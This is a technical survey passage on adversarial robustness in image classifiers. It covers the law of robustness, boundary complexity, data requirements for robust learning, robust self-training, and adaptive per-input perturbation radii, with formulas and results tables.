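More detailed labels may encourage better representations. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the fine classes, then merged its outputs into the coarse ones. It made fewer errors under attack at every radius than a network trained directly on the coarse classes. By contrast, *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports that classifiers become less robust as their task becomes more complex, for example when they must tell dogs from cats as well as from aeroplanes. That work measures the average perturbation needed to cross a boundary, and each additional class adds boundaries to cross.

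### The law of robustness

The lower bounds of Li and colleagues depend on unusually hard labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, assume instead that the training labels contain noise and that the model fits some of it. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label at a given input. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n training examples with a mean squared error of at most σ² − Δ, for some positive Δ. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

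Lipschitz constant ≥ a constant · (Δ/σ) · √(nd/p).

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. The second estimate assumes that the parameters are of moderate size and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, as on a high-dimensional sphere.

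The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels, each +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of the two shares is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the probability that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again up to logarithms in the exponent. So unless L is at least of order √(nd/p), any function in the family is very unlikely to fit, even counting all of them together.

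About nd parameters are also enough when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Unless n is enormous, the points are far apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump at each one. This is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, which applies when there are so many examples that nearly every input has a mislabelled one nearby.

Later work shows how much the bound depends on the distribution. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and obtain a bound of order √(n/p), under which about n parameters might be enough for robustness. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves that the original bound also holds for distributions with somewhat heavier tails, but only if p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. For much larger networks the bound weakens to order n√d/p, and Peter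 shows that this weakening is unavoidable for some distributions.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds require the following numbers of parameters for a Lipschitz constant of order 1:

| Bound | Formula | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke, ambient dimension 3,072 | nd | 154 million |
| Bubeck and Sellke, intrinsic dimension 20 | nk | 1 million |
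| Peter, large networks | n√d | 2.8 million |
| Wu and colleagues | n | 50,000 |

Bubeck and Sellke prove that the intrinsic dimension can replace the ambient dimension on manifolds with enough positive curvature, but nobody knows whether image data satisfy this condition. Wu and colleagues note that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. That parameter count is far below the first figure in the table and compatible with the others.

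Bubeck and Sellke also compare their law with experiments on MNIST, a comparison they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters.

The law assumes label noise because without it the family might contain a smooth function that is always right, such as the distance classifier. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of the task as noise. They also point out that the law does not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. This limitation is important because a robust classifier does not have to reproduce wrong labels.

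### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers because it depends on the scale of the network's score. If a network predicts the sign of its score, multiplying the score by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times as large but leaves every prediction unchanged. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use class stability, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction.

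They consider a finite family of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which roughly corresponds to the number of parameters. Suppose the data satisfy isoperimetry and even the best classifier in the family has an error of R* > 0 on new data. Then, with high probability, every classifier whose training error is at most R* − Δ has a

class stability of at most order (1/Δ)·√(p/(nd)),

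apart from a second term that is small when d is large. This is the 2021 law in a form that does not depend on how the score is scaled. With p close to n, a classifier that fits the training data must have its boundary close to typical inputs, and keeping the boundary at a distance of order 1 takes about nd parameters.

In infinite families, nearby parameter values can give opposite predictions when the scores are close to zero. von Berg and colleagues solve this by dividing the average size of the score by the score's Lipschitz constant. This ratio never exceeds the class stability and obeys a similar law.

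The networks in the experiments had 128 to 2,048 units per layer and were trained to at least 99% training accuracy. Class stability increased with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as the law suggests. But the law gives only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that larger networks are more stable. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The average distance to the boundary can be large even when many inputs are vulnerable. If half the inputs are 0.02 from the boundary and half are 2 away, the class stability is 1.01, but the robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 is at most 50%. The law also places no constraint on a family that contains a perfect classifier, because R* is then zero. It therefore doesn't imply that a robust network must be large when classes are well separated and there is no label noise.

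### Adversarial training can simplify a boundary

If robust boundaries were always more complex, adversarial training should add pieces to them. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* reports the opposite for two interleaved spirals in the plane. The networks had two hidden layers of 30 units and learned from 300 examples per class. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Training | Boundary pieces | Standard accuracy |
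|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 93.60% |
| With random noise added to the inputs | 272 | 99.15% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 99.35% |

The adversarially trained networks also made more stable predictions under random noise, though the experiment did not measure accuracy against an adversary. The difference between robustness to random noise and robustness to an adversary can be very large in high dimensions, as Nakkiran's first example shows, but it matters less in a plane.

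The experiment refutes the idea that robust training always makes a boundary more complicated, but it doesn't refute Nakkiran's claim, which concerns the simplest classifier that can be robust. An ordinary network may use many more pieces than it needs. With few examples on a winding spiral, its boundary had needless bends, and adversarial training removed some. On the points in two diagonal rows, however, ordinary training can produce a straight line, while a more robust boundary needs corners. Sanyal and colleagues saw this in an experiment on similar data, where adversarial training produced the most complex boundary and the widest margin. They judged complexity by eye rather than by counting pieces.

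Counting the pieces of the whole function can lead to a different conclusion from counting the pieces of its boundary. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, counts kinks, the flat surfaces along which the slope of a network with one hidden layer changes. If such a network has k kinks and fits noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/(k + 1)), up to a logarithmic factor, so fitting those labels with fewer kinks requires a steeper function. On the spirals, adversarial training also reduced the number of flat pieces of the whole function, from 1,915 to 1,241. Shmalo's law does not apply there, because the spirals have no label noise and the networks had two hidden layers.

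A boundary can also have many pieces without needing many parameters. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a boundary made of flat pieces needs exponentially many of them to separate two concentric spheres robustly. The proof compares the area of the boundary with that of the largest flat piece that fits into the allowed shell. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, this argument gives at least 10^41 pieces with no adversary and 10^181 at ε = 0.1. But Gilmer and colleagues' network of squaring units can represent a suitable boundary exactly, because it only has to add the squares of the coordinates. Deep ReLU networks can approximate those squares with few parameters, since their number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Both networks rely on the regular shape of the spheres, and the arbitrary labels on Li and colleagues' grid have no such regularity.

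## How much data robustness needs when classes are entangled

When classes are separated, an accurate and robust classifier exists, and a network of ordinary size can fit a training set accurately and robustly. Training may still fail to find that classifier if there are too few examples to determine where a robust boundary should run. On this view, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from limited data and should shrink as the data grow. Entangled classes need more data because a winding boundary takes more examples to learn than a flat one, even without an adversary.

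### Measuring entanglement

Counting the flat pieces a dataset needs would require a perfect classifier, so Kienitz and colleagues use two substitutes that only rank datasets. The first is the accuracy of a linear support vector classifier, which tries to separate two equally large classes with a single flat boundary. They interpret lower accuracy as greater entanglement. The second measures how much a neural network's boundary bends. They take two images from different classes, find the point between them where the network's prediction changes, and compute the Hessian of the network's decision function there. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which is zero wherever a function is linear. They average its singular values over 500 such points.

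The comparison used two similar classes from each dataset: the digits 8 and 9 in MNIST and in SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ankle boots and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. Both measures ranked MNIST as the least entangled, followed by Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Neither measure isolates entanglement. Class overlap also lowers the accuracy of a linear classifier, and multiplying a decision function by ten makes its Hessian ten times as large without moving the boundary. The order of the datasets matches an earlier ranking by intrinsic dimension, so these image datasets cannot show whether entanglement or intrinsic dimension makes a problem hard to learn.

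### What entanglement costs in examples

Kienitz and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could vary each property. One set consists of two interleaved spirals with five different rotation angles. The other has a staircase as its boundary, with one to five steps. To raise the intrinsic dimension they appended coordinates of random noise, and to raise the ambient dimension they appended zeros and rotated the result. For each of 605 combinations they recorded how many training examples a network needed to reach a fixed test accuracy. They then fitted

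examples needed = constant + α · entanglement + β · intrinsic dimension + γ · ambient dimension.

| Additional examples needed for | Spirals | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of entanglement (α) | 168 | 27 |
| One more intrinsic dimension (β) | 10 | 6 |
| One more ambient dimension (γ) | 0.5, not significant | −1.8 |
| The whole range of entanglement tested | 168 | 109 |
| Ten more intrinsic dimensions | 101 | 62 |

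They conclude that entanglement is by far the more important factor. For the spirals, its coefficient is 17 times that of intrinsic dimension, but the rotation angle varied by only one unit while the intrinsic dimension varied by ten. Over the ranges tested, increasing entanglement required less than twice as many additional examples as increasing intrinsic dimension.

The effect of intrinsic dimension also depends on how entangled the classes are. Each added dimension required almost no extra examples with the least wound spirals, but 33 with the most wound ones. On the staircase, the number rose from about 3 for a straight boundary to between 6 and 8 once there was more than one step, and it grew little after that. The narrower gaps between the longer spirals may account for part of the effect.

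With real images, the experimenters could only reduce entanglement. They removed the images with the largest loss gradients, which tend to lie near the boundary, and replaced them with noisy copies of images from the interior of each class. Keeping all of the original images instead of 10% raised the share of the training set a network needed by about 8 percentage points on SVHN and 10 on CIFAR-10. Adding noise dimensions had a significant effect only at the highest level of entanglement. The removed images are also the most likely to be ambiguous or close to the other class, so this experiment too changes several properties at once.

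All these results concern standard accuracy. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) studies adversarial robustness. It derives a perturbation size above which robust training provably requires a more complex decision boundary than accurate training, and finds that leading robust models learn more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. If more complex boundaries take more examples to learn, robustness to perturbations above that size should also take more examples.

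### Covering the neighbourhood of a manifold

A classifier needs to be right only on the data manifold to have perfect standard accuracy, but to be robust it must be right at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube that has the full ambient dimension. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out how densely the training examples must cover the manifold for two methods to classify every point in the tube correctly.

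The two methods are the nearest-neighbour classifier and an idealised form of adversarial training, which is right within a distance r of every training example and may behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Suppose the classes are 2r apart and every point of the manifold has a training example of its own class within a distance δ. As before, the nearest-neighbour classifier then succeeds if δ ≤ 2(r − ε). For the idealised adversarial training to succeed, every point of the tube must lie within r of a training example. A point of the tube may be as far as δ + ε from the nearest example, so this method succeeds if δ ≤ r − ε.

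A factor of two in δ makes a large difference when the intrinsic dimension k is high, because the number of examples needed to cover a manifold grows like δ^(−k). For two parallel flat sheets with r = 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives exact limits. The worst perturbation is perpendicular to the sheet and leaves a point √(δ² + ε²) from its nearest example. The nearest-neighbour classifier then needs δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) and ball-based training needs δ ≤ √(1 − ε²), so

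examples for ball-based training / examples for nearest neighbour = (2/√(1 + ε))^k.

At ε = 0.5 and k = 20 this ratio is about 18,000.

The codimension does not appear in these conditions. It does when the training balls have the same radius ε as the tube. Let V be the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and d the ambient dimension. Dividing the total volume of n balls by the volume of the tube shows that the balls cover at most a share of about

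(n·ε^k / V) · (2π/(d − k))^(k/2)

of the tube. For a flat two-dimensional sheet with examples on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet itself, the exact version of the bound is π/d, or 0.6% in 500 dimensions. With k = 20 and d = 3,072, the same construction covers about one part in 10²⁰.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell infer from their bound that adversarial training needs unrealistic amounts of data, but the bound is less damaging than that suggests. A point on the edge of the tube lies within ε of only one point of a flat sheet, so no finite number of balls of radius ε centred on the sheet can cover the tube. Slightly larger balls can cover it. If the training radius R is between ε and r, a spacing of δ ≤ √(R² − ε²) is enough in any codimension. A network can also classify points outside the balls correctly, even though the idealised method may not.

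In their experiments, however, networks often misclassified points there. They placed two square sheets a distance 2 apart, took 450 training examples on a grid and tested at the points farthest from those examples. After adversarial training at ε = 1, attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the size needed shrank as the codimension grew. Training with 1,682 and 6,498 examples helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. The formula for flat sheets guarantees that this classifier is correct up to ε = 0.75. The test is hard for a network because balls of radius 1 around the two sheets touch, leaving no room for a boundary.

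The MNIST comparison between the nearest-neighbour classifier and an adversarially trained network is inconclusive. Under an attack targeting the network, at ε = 0.5 in the maximum norm, the nearest-neighbour classifier classified 78% of the attacked images correctly and the network classified none correctly. A second attack, designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier, fooled that classifier but not the network.

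Colour photographs are too sparse for nearest-neighbour classification. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured how fast the distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 image shrinks as the sample grows. The rate corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of about 28. At that rate, the sample would need at least 10³¹ images for the nearest one to be within a distance of about 1.

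### No free robustness

Prach and Lampert prove that on some problems every method needs a huge sample to be robust, even though a linear classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust classifier exists. Nearest neighbours may also use more data than necessary.

Suppose a training set has n examples, each with d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. Each of the first d − 1 features is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A fixed function φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every pattern of these features. The last feature equals δ times the label, where δ is small.

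A classifier can reach 100% standard accuracy with a linear rule, the sign of the last feature. A robust classifier rounds the first d − 1 features to +1 or −1 and applies φ, which gives 100% robust accuracy for every ε below 1.

To learn the robust rule, however, a method has to discover φ. Choose φ at random from all possible functions, and let the adversary set the last feature to zero, which takes a perturbation of size δ. If the pattern of a test input did not occur in the training set, the training labels carry no information about its label, so any method is right half the time. There are 2^(d−1) equally likely patterns, and the training set contains at most n of them. Even if the method is right on all of those,

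average robust accuracy ≤ 1/2 + n/2^d ≤ 1/2 + 1/128,

which is less than 51%. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 features are enough.

The proof places no limit on computing time or classifier size. Like Li and colleagues' lower bound on network size, it relies on a tiny feature that an adversary can erase, so in both cases the classes are barely entangled for the accurate classifier but extremely entangled for the robust one.

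Prach and Lampert also prove a bound in the other direction. It assumes that all inputs lie in the unit cube and that some classifier is perfectly robust at radius δ in the maximum norm. If the cube is divided into boxes of side δ or slightly less, a nearest-neighbour classifier is right throughout the ball of radius δ/2 around any input whose box contains a training example. When the training set has 37 times as many examples as there are boxes, at least 99% of inputs fall in such boxes on average, whatever the distribution. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension d, and so does the sample this method needs. At δ = 0.1, even a 20-dimensional cube has 10²⁰ boxes, though if the data lie on a manifold, most are empty and do not add to the sample needed.

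### Which rules the learner has to consider

Learning theory seems to contradict this result. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning asks how many examples are enough to find a classifier nearly as good as the best one in a fixed family, for any data distribution. Without an adversary, that number grows in proportion to the family's VC dimension. For robust learning, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that the best possible method needs only as many examples as ordinary learning does, up to a constant factor.

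The two results are compatible because the second compares a method with the best classifier in a given family. In the example with 23 features, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of 24, but for most choices of φ no linear classifier is robust. The family of all functions φ contains a robust rule but has a VC dimension of 2²², or about 4.2 million. Learning an arbitrary member of that family would take millions of examples with or without an adversary.

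How much data the learner needs thus depends on what it can assume about the robust rule. Suppose it can assume that φ only checks whether an unknown subset of the 22 large features contains an even number of −1s. This family of rules has a VC dimension of 22, and a few dozen examples identify the right one, even though its boundary winds around every corner of the cube. A highly entangled boundary can therefore be learned from few examples if it follows a pattern that the learner's assumptions already favor.

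The amount of data needed also depends on the method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that minimising the worst-case loss on a sample can take arbitrarily more examples than ordinary training, and that robust learning can even fail with any finite number. Requiring the correct label under most perturbations, rather than all, can reduce the number to that of ordinary training. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) still requires the correct label under all perturbations but changes the method. Bagging trains several classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their votes. The combined classifier need not belong to the same family as the individual ones. Bagging needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by the permitted error rate, regardless of the ambient dimension.

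### Sample size and fragile directions in photographs

The labels of photographs are not patternless, so Prach and Lampert tested how well their theorem describes photographs. They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, in which the gap between the highest class score and the next highest gives a radius within which the predicted label provably cannot change. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a large enough radius, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

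On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). More compute on the same images helped much less. With all 50,000 images, accuracy was 62% on test images and 93% on training images, so the networks were large enough to fit the training data robustly, but that robustness did not fully generalise. If the trend continued, reaching 90% on test images would take about 2.4 million training images. That estimate is probably too low, because the gains on MNIST shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Generative models can supply some of the extra images.

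They also looked for a counterpart of the tiny last feature. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the input space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Prach and Lampert kept only some of the 3,072 components of each CIFAR-10 image and trained new networks on the result:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy |
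|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, yet they are enough for 85% standard accuracy. A robust classifier's accuracy on them is about what guessing among ten classes would give. In this respect CIFAR-10 resembles the construction in the proof, but it differs in that its middle components, 17 to 512, help both standard and robust networks. The table also fits the view of Tsipras and colleagues that robust training must give up fragile features even with unlimited data. The steady gain from larger training sets favours the finite-data view, though that gain is in robust accuracy.

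### When correctly labelled perturbations raise the standard error

A shortage of data can lower standard accuracy, though the reason is less obvious. Adversarial training adds examples, which are all correct if the perturbations leave the true label unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correct examples can still reduce standard accuracy, even in a setting with no noise where the true rule has zero standard error and zero robust error.

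The task is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. With fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, as a simple stand-in for the way training a neural network favors some solutions over others.

Their example has three features, and the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the value 1, and the smallest rule that fits it is x₃. The adversary can add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which leaves the true value the same because the changes to x₁ and x₃ cancel. Adding the perturbed example (1, 1, 0), again with the value 1, to the training data changes the smallest rule that fits to ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃. The weight of x₁ has improved from 0 to ½, but x₂ now has a weight of ½ when it should have none.

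Whether this is a net loss depends on how much the features vary. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and their mean squares are 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. In general, let v be the change in the weights caused by the extra data, w the error that remains in them afterwards, and Σ the average of xxᵀ over all inputs. Then

standard error before − standard error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

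The first term is never negative and measures what the method learns from the extra data. The second can be negative if the method spreads the new information into directions where inputs vary a lot. Here the terms are 2.75 and −4.5. The error cannot rise if inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the examples determine every weight, which they always do once there are enough of them.

A large increase also requires the true rule to have a larger sum of squared weights than the rule that ordinary training finds. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a staircase-shaped function. Given a few examples, a smooth curve-fitting method draws a straight line through the steps, and that line is nearly right everywhere. Adding perturbed copies of the examples forces the curve to be flat around each one, which makes it badly wrong where examples are rare.

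### Why unlabelled data help

The harm arises because the method does not account for how inputs vary, and unlabelled inputs supply that information. Robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robust accuracy, first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a robust model on both sets.

For linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting rule never has a higher standard error than the ordinary one, and that its robust error equals its standard error. Consider all rules that fit the labelled examples and give the same prediction before and after any allowed perturbation. The true rule is one of them. Robust self-training picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs differ least from those of the ordinary rule. This is a perpendicular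 projection, with the mean squared difference between predictions as the squared distance, so by Pythagoras' theorem

error of ordinary rule = (distance moved)² + error of new rule.

In the three-feature example, the candidates are t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂ + x₃, and the closest to the ordinary rule has t = 10/11:

| Training | Rule | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | x₃ | 1 |
| With the perturbed example | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃ | 2.75 |
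| Robust self-training | (10/11)x₁ + (1/11)x₂ + x₃ | 0.09 |

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the labelled set grew. They then added 500,000 unlabelled images. At ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, the same network reached these accuracies:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
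| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Unlabelled images improved both the standard and the robust accuracy of the robust network. They also improved the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The robust network's standard accuracy is 4.6 percentage points lower there, compared with 7.9 without the extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would close the gap.

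### When more data widen the gap

The shrinking accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 seems to conflict with the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, where the loss appeared only as they added training images. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) show that a single model can produce both patterns. In their model, each feature is Gaussian with mean μ times the label and standard deviation σ, and the adversary can change every feature by up to ε. The standard and robust learners are both linear with bounded weights, and the gap is the difference between their average losses on unperturbed inputs.

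The ordinary learner gives a feature the right weight as soon as its average in the sample, multiplied by the label, has the right sign. The robust learner uses the feature only if that average exceeds ε. If ε is larger than μ, the robust learner eventually drops the feature, and the gap grows with every added example. If ε is smaller than μ, both learners end up with the same weights and the gap closes. Before that it widens, because the ordinary learner finds the feature sooner. Chen and colleagues prove that it keeps widening at least until the number of examples reaches

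2 ln( 1/(1 − ε/μ) ) · (σ/μ)².

For a weak feature with μ = 0.03 and σ = 1, and an adversary with ε = 0.027, this is about 5,100 examples. The gap may therefore grow with sample size before the trade-off disappears, or it may shrink but level off above zero. Photographs contain features of many strengths, so some gaps may be closing while others are still growing.

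## The case that one fixed perturbation radius is the wrong demand

Robust accuracy uses the same radius ε for every input, even when an input of another class is closer than ε. The ε-balls around two such inputs overlap, and no classifier can assign both labels to the points they share, so more data or a larger network cannot help with these inputs. Some researchers conclude that requiring a fixed radius causes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and that the radius should depend on each input's distance from other classes.

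### A spiral whose gap narrows

In one example, two spiral arms, one for each class, tighten towards the centre. The classes alternate along any ray from the centre, and each crossing is 0.8 times as far out as the next. The gap between the classes at a distance ρ from the centre is therefore about 0.2ρ. The arms run from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = 1 in about five turns, and the gap grows from about 0.025 near the centre to 0.2 at the rim. Because the spiral is logarithmic and the data is spread evenly along the arms, equal ranges of ρ hold equal amounts of data.

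A classifier whose boundary runs midway between the arms makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. With ε = 0.05, an adversary can push every input with ρ below 0.5 across that boundary, which is 44% of the data. A classifier can become more robust by giving the centre to one class:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary midway between the arms | 100% | 56% |
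| Gives the centre (ρ below 0.5) to one class | 78% | 78% |
| Same, but correct on inputs more than 0.05 from the other class | 92% | 78% |

The third classifier recovers the inputs with ρ above 0.25. Closer to the centre, the gap between the arms is smaller than ε, so a classifier that labels both arms correctly there is not robust on either.

A smaller fixed radius avoids the conflict, but full robustness would limit ε to 0.0125, although inputs at the rim could withstand changes of almost 0.1. Each input could instead have its own radius, slightly less than half its distance to the other class. Balls with these radii around inputs of different classes never meet, because the two radii add up to less than the distance between the inputs. The midway classifier is right throughout every ball, so its standard and robust accuracy are both 100%.

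### Robustness regions that depend on the distribution

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, extend this idea to any distribution, including those with overlapping classes. Their ideal classifier gives each point of the space the Bayes label of the nearest input that can occur. It agrees with the Bayes classifier on the data, so it loses no standard accuracy. Elsewhere it works like the distance classifier for separated classes.

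In place of a ball, each input x gets the region

V(x) = all x′ that are closer to x than to any input with the other Bayes label.

If the inputs with the other label fill a straight line in the plane, V(x) is the inside of a parabola with x at its focus. V(x) always contains the ball around x whose radius is half the distance from x to the nearest input with the other label, and it can extend much further in directions away from those inputs. An input with two equally likely labels counts as having the other label when defining the region of every other input, and its own region contains only itself.

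The classifier is right throughout V(x) because if x has Bayes label 1 and x′ lies in V(x), then x′ is closer to x than to any input with label 0, so its nearest input has label 1. Robust accuracy over these regions therefore equals the Bayes classifier's accuracy, the highest possible. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust over strictly larger regions around every input, though one may be robust over larger regions around some inputs.

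The regions depend on the true distribution, so a practical method can only approach them. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use smaller regions, which contain x′ only if its distance to x is less than κ times its distance to the other label, for a κ below 1. They call a method neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ, its robust accuracy on these regions approaches the Bayes accuracy as the sample grows.

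A k-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on n examples converges to the Bayes accuracy only if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Neighbourhood consistency also requires k to grow faster than log n, because the vote must be right everywhere in a region. On a line, n examples form about n different groups of k neighbours. If each group's vote is wrong with probability e^(−ck), about n·e^(−ck) groups will be wrong. The constant c is small where the labels are nearly balanced, so k must grow faster than log n for this number to shrink to zero everywhere.

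Kernel classifiers, which weight each example's vote by its distance, meet the definition if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance and its scale shrinks slowly enough. This rapid decline lets the nearer examples dominate the vote even far from the data, where every example is distant. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, can fail to meet the definition even when their standard accuracy converges, because cells away from the data never receive an example.

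Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on circles of different sizes with 20% of the labels flipped. With an exponential kernel, robust accuracy approached the maximum of 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With a polynomial kernel, standard accuracy was good, but robust accuracy did not converge and was worse for larger κ. The test used only 20 points in each of three trials, so it confirms little beyond the direction of the theory.

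### How far the two best classifiers can differ

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently proposed a similar change. They begin with two equally likely inputs that have different labels and lie less than ε apart. The most robust classifier gives both the same label, so it disagrees with the most accurate one on half the data. A learning method therefore cannot approach both classifiers.

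Whether a given radius r is safe depends on the margin rate, Φ(r), which Chowdhury and Urner define as the share of inputs within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary. They prove that at radius r, the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most Φ(r) above the lowest possible, and the most robust classifier's standard error is at most Φ(r) above the Bayes error. On the narrowing spiral, Φ(0.02) is about 11%, so at a fixed radius of 0.02 neither gap exceeds about 11 percentage points.

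When labels are noisy, two classifiers can have similar error rates but disagree on many inputs. In another of their examples, the data fill two separate rectangles of height 2, and label 1 has a probability of 51% in the upper half of each and 49% in the lower half. The Bayes classifier splits both rectangles across the middle and has a standard error of 49%, but its robust error at ε = 0.05 is 51.6%. Giving each rectangle a single label lowers the robust error to 50% and raises the standard error to 50%. The standard errors differ by only one percentage point, but the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

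A fixed radius can also be too small for some points. Chowdhury and Urner place one class at (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9), and the other at (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). The gap on the left is 0.2, so no radius above 0.1 allows full robustness. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for that radius, but it passes only 0.1 from the lower right point, even though the gap on the right is 1.1. A boundary that rises to the right would be much safer there, but it would not score higher on robust accuracy at ε = 0.1.

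The adaptive robust loss counts an error at an input if the classifier gives the wrong label, or if it changes its label inside a ball where the Bayes classifier (extended off the data by the nearest-input rule) does not. Under this loss, the Bayes classifier has the same error with and without an adversary, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy disappears by definition. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) develops the argument further.

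Applying the loss to a sample involves measuring the distance from each training example to the nearest example with a different label, then drawing a ball around each example whose radius is a fraction c of that distance. For c up to 1/2, balls with different labels do not overlap. If the labels are noise-free, a nearest-neighbour classifier still converges to zero error when random points from these balls are added to the training set, each with the label of its centre. However, the number of examples used in the proof grows exponentially with the ambient dimension.

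In their experiments, Chowdhury and Urner trained small networks on 1,000 points from curves in the plane, with four added points per example. They used c = 2/3, which is outside the range of the proof. Each cell below gives the standard error followed by the adaptive robust loss, and the middle column takes the best fixed radius separately for each measure:

| Curves | No added points | Best fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
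|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 10.4% / 28.8% | 7.1% / 16.9% | 3.8% / 14.0% |
| S-figure | 4.4% / 35.2% | 1.6% / 4.3% | 1.7% / 3.9% |
| NNN | 21.2% / 38.4% | 9.5% / 19.7% | 4.0% / 9.0% |
| Circles | 1.3% / 44.8% | 0% / 17.8% | 0% / 25.4% |
| Boxes | 8.0% / 34.3% | 7.8% / 22.3% | 7.5% / 20.8% |

The adaptive radius gave the lowest standard error, or tied for it, on six small real-world tabular datasets, but on two of them its adaptive loss was higher than with no added points. The tests checked ten random points in each ball instead of searching for the worst one. That may be adequate in the plane, but the same check would be weak evidence for images.

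### Training with a radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, applied individual radii to image networks. The network first trains with one radius for all images, usually for ten passes through the data, because its early errors would otherwise shrink every radius. The method then attacks each image with a radius slightly larger than its last one. If the network still gives the correct label, the radius grows. If it fails, the method tries the old radius, and reduces it if the network fails there too. It averages the result with the old radius to avoid sudden changes, then trains on the image perturbed within the new radius. If the network already misclassifies an image, the method trains on that image unperturbed.

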